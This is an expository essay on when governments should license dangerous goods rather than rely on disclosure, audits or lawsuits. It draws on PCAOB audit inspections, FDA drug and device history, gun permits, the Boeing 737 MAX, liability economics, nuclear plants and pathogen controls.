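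George Kramer, a former lawyer at the board, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds of the fall from 20 to 8 per cent happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Firms can privately contest a draft report, and the board or the SEC can then remove findings. The board's new chairman and his chief of staff both used to work at Ernst & Young, and Kramer could find no public statement on whether they had recused themselves from the firm's case. He admits that he is speculating about a confidential process. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also improved sharply, which might reflect better audits or more lenient inspectors. Elsewhere, problems seem to have become more common. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that in a survey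 of regulators in 52 jurisdictions, the three-year average rate of problems rose from 30 to 33 per cent.

The board's legal position is secure for now but weaker than it was. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld its existence but made its members easier to remove. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025) traces the proposal to a separate 2024 bill. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. An accountant is also challenging the board's funding, appointments and disciplinary system in court. In June 2026 an appeals court ruled only that he could not sue anonymously, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

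The PCAOB therefore continues to work under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In November 2026 it approved a five-year plan and a 2027 budget of $350 million, down from $362.1 million for 2026 (PCAOB, 2025). The SEC still has to approve the new budget (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The PCAOB plans to focus more on audit firms' own quality control systems, according to its *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*. Yet it has proposed dropping a requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate those systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Public inspectors depend on politicians for their jobs and funding, though not on audit firms for business.

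### When nobody agrees on the test

The colleges in Gujarat could recheck an auditor's readings because they measured the same chimney with the same standard method. If experts do not agree on how to measure a danger, a second opinion can show that two people disagree but not who is right. An accuracy bonus would then reward auditors for guessing the rechecker's conclusion, whether or not it is true. Courts also can't easily call an auditor negligent if there is no accepted way to do the work.

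When disasters are rare, a certifier's track record is little help in judging its accuracy. Suppose a certifier puts a chemical plant's yearly chance of a catastrophic explosion at 1 in 10,000 when the true chance is 1 in 100. The plant would still have about a 90 per cent chance of running for ten years without an explosion (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so the certifier would probably keep its reputation for a decade despite understating the risk a hundredfold.

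The lack of a test also makes it easier for a client to choose a favourable auditor. A factory that exceeds a clear pollution limit can pass only by finding an auditor willing to lie, whereas a company whose risk is a matter of opinion can look for an expert who sincerely thinks the risk is low. Outside assessors of AI developers often have no agreed test to apply. Random assignment would stop the company from choosing the most optimistic assessor, but the result would then depend on which assessor was drawn. A regulator could instead assign two assessors to work independently and publish both estimates, so that readers can at least see how much they differ.

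## What does requiring permission in advance gain, and what does it cost?

Under licensing, a public authority has to judge a product before anyone has much experience with it. The most informative cases are products that have been regulated by more than one method. American drugs moved from labelling rules to licensing between 1906 and 1962, and for decades Europe certified the same high-risk medical devices that the United States licensed.

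### How American drugs came to need permission

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell an untested medicine as long as the label was truthful. The label had to give the amount of alcohol, opium, cocaine and a few other listed drugs. Officials could seize a product that was adulterated or falsely labeled, but they could not act against a poisonous medicine if its label was accurate.

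In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, and shipped it across the country as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

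*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the FDA sent almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles of Massengill's elixir. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. The FDA could legally seize the product because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

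A stricter labelling rule would probably not have saved many of the victims. Massengill did not know that its solvent was poisonous, so it could not have warned anyone, and few doctors would have recognised the name diethylene glycol on a label. No rule required anyone to check whether the elixir was safe, although medical journals had already linked the solvent to kidney damage and, as Ballentine notes, a few simple tests on animals would have shown that the elixir was lethal.

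Congress passed such a rule in 1938. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes how the FDA then changed from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones. A company had to submit evidence of safety, but it did not need the FDA's explicit approval and could normally start selling if the agency raised no objection within 60 days.

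| Law | What the maker had to do before selling a new drug | If the FDA did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Label it truthfully | The maker could sell |
| 1938 | Submit evidence that it was safe | The maker could sell after a waiting period |
| 1962 | Show that it was safe and effective, and obtain approval | The maker could not sell |

Thalidomide, a sedative that European doctors were giving to pregnant women for nausea, nearly reached the American market under the 60-day rule. An American company applied to sell it in 1960, but the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the evidence of safety incomplete, which restarted the waiting period each time. *The Origins of Regulations for Pharmaceutical Products and Medical Devices* (Fraser, Redberg and Melvin, 2025) describes how she held out against lobbying and legal threats. In countries without such a check, mainly in Europe,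 thalidomide caused an estimated 2,000 deaths and left 10,000 children with birth defects. The small number of cases in the United States occurred partly because the company had given doctors free samples for "research".

Congress responded in 1962 by requiring the FDA's approval for every new drug. It also made companies prove, with controlled trials, that their drugs worked. The second requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which Kelsey had kept off the market under the old law because of doubts about its safety. It was also the one that made drug development much slower and more expensive, and economists have mostly argued about whether its benefits justified this.

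### How many good drugs did the 1962 law keep out?

The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) counted "new chemical entities", drugs based on a molecule nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market to predict how many they would have introduced without the new law, and blamed the law for the shortfall.

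Peltzman then looked for a benefit that might offset this loss. If companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, he reasoned, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, and sales of new drugs would have fallen soon after launch. The sales records showed no clear sign of such a fall, so he concluded that the law had kept few useless drugs off the market. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, gives his estimate of the net cost as $300 million to $400 million a year, in illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. Milton Friedman publicised the findings in a *Newsweek* column. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes policymakers' reception of such estimates as "exceedingly chilly".

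Other economists, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), soon challenged Peltzman's method. The number of new drugs had peaked in 1959 and was already falling when Congress acted. It fell in other countries too, perhaps because chemists had used up the easier discoveries. Economists who used Britain as a comparison found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On that evidence, the law caused a large part of the American decline, but Peltzman was wrong to blame it for the whole shortfall.

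His argument about useless drugs has less support. The 1962 law also required the FDA to review some 3,400 drugs it had cleared since 1938 and decide which ones worked. According to Fraser and colleagues, the agency lacked the staff to start until 1966, when it brought in panels of outside experts. By 1984 it had judged about three in ten of the products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of these for decades, so steady sales were poor evidence that a drug worked.

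William Wardell's team at the University of Rochester identified drugs that American patients were missing, which Peltzman could not observe, by comparing the United States with Britain. They reported in an article for the Cato Institute that in nine areas of medicine between 1962 and 1979, there were three to four times as many new drugs available only in Britain as drugs available only in the United States. When both countries got a drug, Britain was about twice as likely to get it first, often by many years. This became known as the drug lag.

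A lag does harm only if the missing drugs are better than what patients already have. British patients with angina and high blood pressure could use several beta blockers, a family of heart drugs, years before Americans could, and some Americans must have died for lack of them. But one beta blocker, practolol, turned out to damage patients' eyes and abdomens, and its British maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s, before it had reached the American market.

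### Can a licensing agency be quick?

Much of the drug lag came from a shortage of reviewers. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has aimed to decide most applications by a deadline. Approval times fell sharply. Between 2001 and 2010 the FDA typically reviewed new drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts, and about 64 per cent of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe reached Americans first. The companies still had to run the same long trials, which take far more time than the review.

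Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews were worth well over 100,000 years of life to patients. They estimated the harm at 56,000 years of life at most, assuming that slower review would have stopped every drug that was submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

However, deadlines may have made some decisions worse. Carpenter (2007) presented early work on the effects of FDA review deadlines, and he and three colleagues published a fuller analysis in 2012. Approvals bunched just before the deadline, and drugs approved then were more likely to need severe safety warnings or be withdrawn later. This does not cancel the gain from speed, but it suggests that a regulator with a deadline and too few staff will sometimes approve what it would otherwise have questioned.

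A single standard of proof for every disease is also hard to justify. Under the FDA's usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one for different diseases. They found the best threshold was about 28 per cent for advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it. Dying patients lose little by trying a drug that fails, but a great deal if the regulator rejects one that works. The result depends on how much weight each error gets, and patients disagree about that.

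### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

The United States began licensing medical devices in 1976, after faulty heart valves and pacemakers had killed patients and the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, had been linked to infections. Since then the riskiest new devices have needed the FDA's approval, but the makers of most devices need only show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

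Europe chose mandatory certification for medical devices mainly to help trade. Fraser and colleagues found that pacemaker companies, which were worried about conflicting national rules, had helped draft the first European law at a time when the European Commission had almost no expertise in devices. One certificate from a notified body would let a maker sell in every member state. The notified body had to be satisfied that the device was safe and performed as the maker intended. The FDA also required proof that the device helped patients, which often meant a large randomised trial.

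Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, regulators or manufacturers had issued a safety alert or recall for 27 per cent of the 232 devices approved first in Europe and 14 per cent of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjusting for device type, company size and other differences, they found that devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. This estimate is very uncertain (1.4 to 6.2) because only 11 of the devices approved first in the United States had an alert or recall.

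European patients did get devices sooner. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports a typical gap of one month for devices that took the FDA's easier route, but just over three years for those that needed a full new approval. Some never reached the United States. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister's *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (2014) found that only seven of 27 cardiovascular devices newly certified in Europe also had FDA approval.

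The safety comparison has several weaknesses. An alert may concern a fatal defect or a misprinted manual, so the number of alerts doesn't measure the number of injuries. Manufacturers also choose where to launch. If they take their riskier designs to Europe first, those designs might have caused more alerts anywhere, and the true gap could be smaller than the measured one. European records are also poor. A review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, describes researchers who asked the makers of 192 devices with British safety alerts for basic information, such as the clinical evidence behind the approval. Four makers supplied it. If European alerts are missing too, the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

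Comparisons within the United States are also inconclusive. According to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, some studies found more recalls among devices that took the FDA's easier route, and others found more among those that went through full approval. These results are hard to interpret because the FDA requires the strictest review for the most dangerous devices.

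### What did the extra testing buy?

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, put a value on the delay and the information for one device, the coronary stent, a small tube that holds open a blocked artery. They used monthly hospital records from 2004 to 2013. On average, European doctors could choose among 39 stents and American doctors among 11, and stents that reached both markets came to Europe ten months earlier. But researchers had published a trial for just 20 per cent of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85 per cent of those approved by the FDA. The American trials were also larger, with an average of 1,313 patients compared with 280 in the European trials.

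To find out whether doctors valued this information, Grennan and Town tracked stent use in Europe while some of the stents were in American trials. Use of those stents increased and became steadier, as expected if doctors were learning that the stents worked. Use of stents outside the trials showed neither change. European doctors seem to have learned almost nothing from using them, because nobody systematically recorded which patients did well with which stent.

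In one economic model, the best policy would have required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe did, a length statistically indistinguishable from what the FDA already required. Europe would have gained 3 to 7 per cent in total value by requiring more testing. European patients and firms also benefited from the FDA's stricter requirements, and would have been 6.4 per cent worse off if the FDA had lowered them to the European level.

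The model supports stricter testing of stents, which doctors watch closely and which are fairly easy to compare in a trial. It is much weaker evidence for the value of a safety rule, because Europe and the United States applied a similar safety standard and the comparison covers only the extra evidence of effectiveness. Grennan and Town also found that hospitals could possibly replace some of this testing by tracking patients after approval. Shorter trials and better tracking together would be worth 15 to 18 per cent if doctors learned as much from the tracking as from a trial, at no extra cost, but no country has tracking that good.

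Europe has since moved part of the way towards the American method. It passed new rules in 2017, after a long review and the scandal over PIP breast implants. According to the European Commission, the changes include scrutiny of high-risk devices by a panel of experts before sale and stricter criteria for choosing and supervising notified bodies. Makers must also provide more clinical evidence, but private certifiers still issue the certificates.

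The stricter rules have proved hard to apply. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the European Union repeatedly extended the deadlines to avoid device shortages and give certifiers and manufacturers time to catch up. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules after finding some procedures too complex and costly. It expects the changes to save €3.3 billion a year, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). The Parliament's public health committee has since kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

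### Licensing the buyer of a handgun

A government can also license the person who buys a product. Handguns offer a test of this, and many of their victims never bought one. American federal law requires licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check a buyer's criminal record at the time of sale. Some states have extended the check to private sales. Others go further and require buyers to get a permit from the police or another public agency, often by applying in person and giving fingerprints. Permits might do more than checks because a person buying a gun for a criminal may be willing to fill in a form at a shop but not to visit a police station.

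Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun in 1995. *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) compared the state with a weighted mixture of other states whose homicide rates had followed a similar path before the law. Over the next ten years, Connecticut had about 40 per cent fewer gun homicides than the mixture predicted, and no similar fall in other homicides.

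Missouri, by contrast, repealed its permit law in 2007. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the repeal increased gun homicides by 47 per cent and gun suicides by 23 per cent. Using a longer series of data, it put the fall in Connecticut's gun homicides at 28 per cent. It found no such benefit when Maryland and Pennsylvania extended background checks without requiring permits. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019) studied California's wider background checks and also found no change in gun deaths over ten years.

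Critics doubt that estimates based on so few states are reliable. Most of the synthetic Connecticut in the first study was Rhode Island, which is so small that a few dozen killings can change its homicide rate a great deal. The estimate's fall from 40 to 28 per cent shows how much it depends on the years and comparison states that researchers choose. Missouri also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence in the same year that it repealed its permit law, and unrest in Ferguson in 2014 may have affected later killings.

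Even so, gun deaths moved in opposite directions when one state added permits and another dropped them, which is some evidence that permits work. Police records also support the explanation about buyers. Among guns recovered by Missouri police, the share first sold by dealers in the state rose from just over half to about 72 per cent after the repeal. Permits probably save some lives, but the evidence is too thin to tell how many.

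Waiting for a permit can also leave people in danger. In 2015 a New Jersey woman with a restraining order against a former boyfriend applied for a handgun permit. State law gave the police 30 days to decide, but she was still waiting six weeks after applying when he stabbed her to death outside her home. Nobody can know whether a gun would have saved her, and a study of homicide rates would include her death without linking it to the delay.

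### What the regulator didn't see on the Boeing 737 MAX

A licence is only as reliable as the authority's knowledge of the product. In the United States, a new type of passenger aircraft needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which calls it a certificate. But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

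Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in steep climbs. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's command. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

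The FAA never had complete information about Boeing's MCAS software. Boeing originally designed it to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and made the software work at lower speeds, but it did not update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that Boeing had given separate FAA teams fragments of information about MCAS, so none could judge the whole system. The FAA had also handed Boeing the job of approving much of the work on flight controls.

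Investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed pilots would react in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of the test, but the investigators found no sign that they had told the agency. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the employees doing checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

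These employees faced the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by their clients, and more directly, since Boeing also controlled their careers. But delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became far safer. On the MAX, Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model and wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots, so it had strong reasons to present MCAS as a minor change.

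The FAA was also slow to withdraw its permission. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries already had. Congress then required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS and gave the agency more control over which company employees may act on its behalf.

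### When the licensed run the licensing

The people who know a trade best usually work in it, and they gain if fewer competitors enter. Most members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists. After dentists complained that teeth-whitening businesses charged low prices, the board ordered dozens of those businesses to stop work. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not automatically exempt from competition law.

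*Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) tested whether stricter licensing of dentists improved patients' dental health. It used the dental records of several hundred new Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with different requirements. Recruits from the stricter states did not have healthier teeth. Patients in those states paid more, and dentists earned about 12 per cent more than in the most lenient states. Because every state licensed dentists, the study can show the effects of tougher exams and tighter limits on dentists from elsewhere, but not what would happen without licensing.

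A study of midwives comes closer to testing that. Around 1900 many American midwives had no formal training, and states and cities began licensing them at different times over the next four decades. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* that licensing cut maternal deaths by about 7 per cent. Many mothers died of infections that cleaner hands and instruments could prevent, so even a basic requirement could save lives. The two studies' different results make sense if the first requirements remove the most dangerous practitioners and later ones mostly remove competitors.

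Firms can benefit from barriers to entry without controlling the regulator. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that as drug development became more expensive and risky, innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies, which could afford long trials and survive a rejection. According to *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, average research costs per new drug rose from $138 million in the 1970s to $1.3 billion in 2005. Small firms have to raise this money whatever caused the increase. Regulation accounts for only part of it, because the figures include the cost of drugs that failed and companies may also have moved on to harder diseases.

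### Which gains and costs recur?

Licensing has done the most good where it made someone run a test that the seller would otherwise have skipped. The animal tests that Massengill never ran would have been cheap. The stent trials were expensive, but doctors learned things from them that they had not learned from years of ordinary use. A government could require the same tests under mandatory certification, but under licensing an official can also keep asking questions while the product stays off the market, as Kelsey did. This is most valuable when the harm is irreversible or slow to appear, because a recall would come too late for the people already hurt.

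Requiring permission in advance almost always delays products, reduces choice and favors large firms. The length of the delay depends a good deal on the regulator's money and staff, as the FDA's experience after 1992 shows. Officials also have a reason to accept too much delay, because families know whom to blame when an approved drug kills someone, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely learn that it existed.

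Not every regulator has this bias towards caution. Boeing knew far more about the 737 MAX than the FAA did, and delaying the aircraft would have cost airlines, workers and shareholders a great deal. The FAA approved it on incomplete evidence and then hesitated to ground it. An authority that cannot judge an application for itself may be slow with newcomers and lenient with large established firms. If so, the public waits longer for new products without being any safer.

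## Which goods are too destructive for disclosure and certification?

Disclosure and voluntary certification leave a dangerous product on sale and rely on others to penalise its maker financially for the danger. If customers and investors do not, the main remaining deterrent is a lawsuit. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell worked out when the threat of a lawsuit makes firms careful enough and when the state should regulate them directly.

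*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares lawsuits with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anybody would sue, and what each method costs to run. Lawsuits work well when a firm understands its own risks better than an official could. They are also cheap, because courts examine a firm's conduct only after it has hurt somebody, whereas a regulator has to check everyone (Shavell 2012). But lawsuits fail when victims cannot trace the harm to its source or the firm cannot pay.

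The last two points are easiest to see in a formula from *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983). Let *x* be what a firm spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm, *y* the firm's assets and *q* the chance that victims sue. Society would like the firm to choose the *x* that makes this total as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

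A firm that fears only lawsuits minimises a different total:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

The term min(*h*, *y*) is the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller, since victims cannot collect more than the firm owns. The two totals match only if victims always sue and the firm can always pay. Shavell found that combining regulation with liability is usually best, but that if *q* or *y* is low enough, regulation alone does just as well because liability no longer makes any firm more careful than the rules require.

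### A firm that ignores a trillion-dollar risk

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 0.1 per cent risk each year of an accident that would do $1 trillion of harm. Precautions costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. The expected harm is $1 billion a year (0.001 × $1 trillion), so the precautions would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. But the firm can lose only the $10 billion it is worth, so its expected liability is $10 million a year. The firm declines the precautions because they would reduce that liability by only $5 million a year, far less than they cost.

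The precautions would pay for themselves only if the firm had at least $200 billion to lose. Even then, the firm would refuse some worthwhile precautions. If spending a further $150 million a year would halve the remaining risk, society would save another $250 million, but a firm worth $200 billion would save only $50 million.

Publishing these figures need not change the firm's decision. Its managers already know them. Its shareholders can lose no more than the $10 billion, so the precautions are worth $5 million a year to them too. According to *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), well-informed customers will pay less for a product that endangers them. They have less reason to pay for strangers' safety. If the firm's customers would suffer 1 per cent of the $1 trillion, the precautions are worth $5 million a year to them, and the firm is still far short of $100 million.

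Disclosure could also prompt managers to take precautions because they don't want to be responsible for a catastrophe, whatever it would cost the firm. Citizens who read the figures might demand a law, but it would have to require the precautions, because disclosure alone has not made them worth paying for to the firm.

### What could compulsory insurance repair?

The government could instead make the firm buy insurance for the full $1 trillion. If the insurer can see what precautions the firm takes, it will charge about $1 billion a year without them and $500 million with them. The firm will then take the precautions, because they cost $100 million and save it $500 million in premiums.

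Insurance would also discourage activities whose expected harm exceeds their value, even when firms follow the safety rules. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may be wrong to build the plant at all. In the trillion-dollar example, a rule that forced the firm to take the precautions would still leave $500 million a year in expected harm, of which the firm would bear $5 million. If the business were worth only $200 million a year to its owners and customers, it would continue at society's expense. If the firm had to pay the full premium, it would close. A licensing authority could also stop it, but only if the law let the authority consider whether the activity was worth the risk, not just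 whether the applicant had followed the rules.

Insurance can make matters worse if the insurer cannot see how careful the firm is. The insurer then has to charge the same premium however careful the firm is, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take even the cheap precautions it would have taken without insurance to protect its own $10 billion. An insurer can easily check whether a utility has installed a safety device, but judging how well the utility trains its operators is much harder.

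Shavell (2005) showed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that a government could avoid this by requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets instead. The owners' own money would stay at risk, so they would have a reason to be careful. But an asset requirement keeps out some firms whose work is worth its risks, and a requirement anywhere near $1 trillion would keep out nearly every company in the world.

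Insurers could not cover a harm of that size anyway. In 2025 the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, together had less than $1 trillion in capital, and they also needed it for hurricanes and earthquakes. A $50 billion policy would be more realistic, but the precautions would then be worth only $30 million a year to the firm: $25 million in lower premiums and a $5 million reduction in its own expected losses.

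### Six tests

Shavell's work, together with the evidence on disclosure and auditing, suggests six tests for whether a good is too dangerous to leave to disclosure and certification:

1. Could the harm exceed anyone's ability to pay? If so, neither the firm nor its insurer faces the full cost.
2. Would it fall on people outside the sale? They cannot protect themselves by choosing another product.
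3. Is it impossible to undo? Lawsuits, recalls and emergency orders mostly begin after something has gone wrong, and money does not bring back the dead.
4. Are accidents too rare to learn from? Insurers then cannot price the risk, and nobody can tell a good certifier from a lucky one.
5. Do some buyers want the harm? A truthful warning about how many people a product could kill would attract them.
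6. Is the information itself dangerous? A published weakness can help an attacker before anybody fixes it.

No fixed number of "yes" answers makes a licence necessary. Governments license many goods for which most of the answers would be "no", including medicines, whose harms fall mainly on the patients who take them. The right remedy also depends on which answers are "yes". If the only problem is that the harm would be too large to pay for, and engineers know how to prevent it, mandatory certification to a strict standard may be enough, since a firm that fails cannot sell the product. A licence is most useful where there is no agreed standard, or where someone has to decide on the public's behalf how much risk is acceptable. A private certifier has no authority to make that decision and, like its client, could not pay for a catastrophe.

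*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 discussion of American practice, favours relying on lawsuits for very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing rules for everything that might go wrong would be slow and expensive. That makes sense for an unlikely $5 million accident at a company with billions in the bank, but much less sense if the damages would be many times what the company could pay.

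Governments rarely state such tests in their laws, but many of their rules are consistent with them.

| Good | Tests it most clearly meets | Main American control |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger spacecraft | Victims outside the sale | A licence that limits risk to the public; disclosure and consent for passengers |
| Nuclear power plants | Unpayable and lasting harm to outsiders; few accidents | A licence, with compulsory insurance up to a cap |
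| Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium | All six | A ban on private weapons; licences, guards and secrecy |
| Dangerous pathogens | All six | Government approval of laboratories and staff; a ban on weapons |
| Synthetic DNA | Buyers who want harm; dangerous information | Certified suppliers for federally funded buyers |
| Chemical plants | Victims outside the sale; dangerous information | Safety rules, with limited access to worst-case estimates |

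### Passengers may consent, but the neighbours can't

American law on private spaceflight treats the people who buy a dangerous product differently from bystanders it might harm. A company that wants to carry passengers into space must tell them in writing about the risks, the vehicle's safety record, and the fact that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. Passengers can ask questions before signing a consent form. Congress has largely barred the FAA from setting safety rules to protect passengers, except in response to deaths, serious injuries or close calls. In 2024 it extended that bar to January 2028.

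For everyone else, the company needs a licence. The FAA will allow a launch only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 1 in 10,000, according to *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, a government compilation of federal rules. At 200 launches a year, all at the limit, that would mean about one death or serious injury every 50 years. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million risk from any launch. That limit is ten times higher for people who work at neighbouring launch operations.

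Passengers can lawfully accept a far greater risk. The crew died on two of the government's 135 Space Shuttle flights. A company that expected its spacecraft to be as dangerous could still sell seats to passengers it had properly warned, as long as it protected people on the ground.

An average can hide a small chance of a terrible accident. One chance in 10 million of killing 1,000 people has the same expected casualties as one chance in 10,000 of killing one person. The FAA therefore has a separate rule for high-consequence events. An operator must be able to end a flight that goes wrong, show that no foreseeable failure would do much harm to people in areas the operator does not control, or demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough. The *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, from an FAA advisory committee,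 recommends redefining this rule and reviewing the risk criteria in general.

The company must also insure against the largest loss the FAA considers probable, typically $100 million to $500 million according to the reference site PolicyRisk. The policy is affordable because a stray rocket can do only limited damage. Spaceflight therefore meets few of the other tests, and the licence exists mainly because the people underneath a rocket never agreed to the flight.

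### Nuclear plants and bomb material

A nuclear accident can cost more than the plant's owner can pay. Japanese law made TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, liable without limit for the 2011 accident there. But TEPCO had only 120 billion yen of compulsory insurance, and the government later estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. The state took control of TEPCO in 2012 to keep it from collapsing.

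The United States requires a licence to build or run a nuclear plant, and makes owners pay part of the cost of an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each site to carry private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident cost more than that, the owners of every American reactor would have to contribute, bringing the total to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any costs above it. Critics call the cap a subsidy, since owners do not pay for the risk above it. Supporters reply that no company would have built a reactor without the cap.

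Sharing the cost of an accident gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and an insurer uses its ratings when setting premiums. This is private certification with an unusually strong motive. But it supplements licensing, and a bad rating does not by itself close a plant.

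Severe accidents are too rare for regulators to license reactors on operating experience alone. Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with severe accidents at only three plants. Regulators therefore ask engineers to estimate how often combinations of pumps, valves and operators would fail, and to defend those estimates. A licence doesn't guarantee that the estimates are right, but someone outside the company has to examine them before the plant starts.

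Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium raise a different problem, because the most dangerous buyer is one who would succeed in making a weapon. American law forbids private people to make nuclear weapons. Companies and universities need a licence to possess the material, and must guard and account for it. Information about weapon design is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

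Both the licences and the secrecy have sometimes failed. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when another publication printed similar information. In 2007 undercover government investigators obtained a licence for less dangerous radioactive material for a fake company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then tightened its checks on new applicants.

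### Dangerous pathogens

After somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, Congress tightened control of dangerous germs and toxins. A laboratory must register with the federal government before holding any that are on the official list, and the government can inspect the laboratory and refuse it. The FBI must also check each person who will have access. The legal term is registration, but this is licensing, because nobody may start without approval. Control of smallpox is even tighter, because the World Health Organization allows only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, to keep the virus.

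Pathogens meet all six tests. A released pathogen could spread to people who had never heard of the laboratory, no laboratory could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and nobody could undo the infections. Major outbreaks from laboratories are too rare to give a reliable estimate of the risk. Some people would use a pathogen to cause harm, and some research results could help them.

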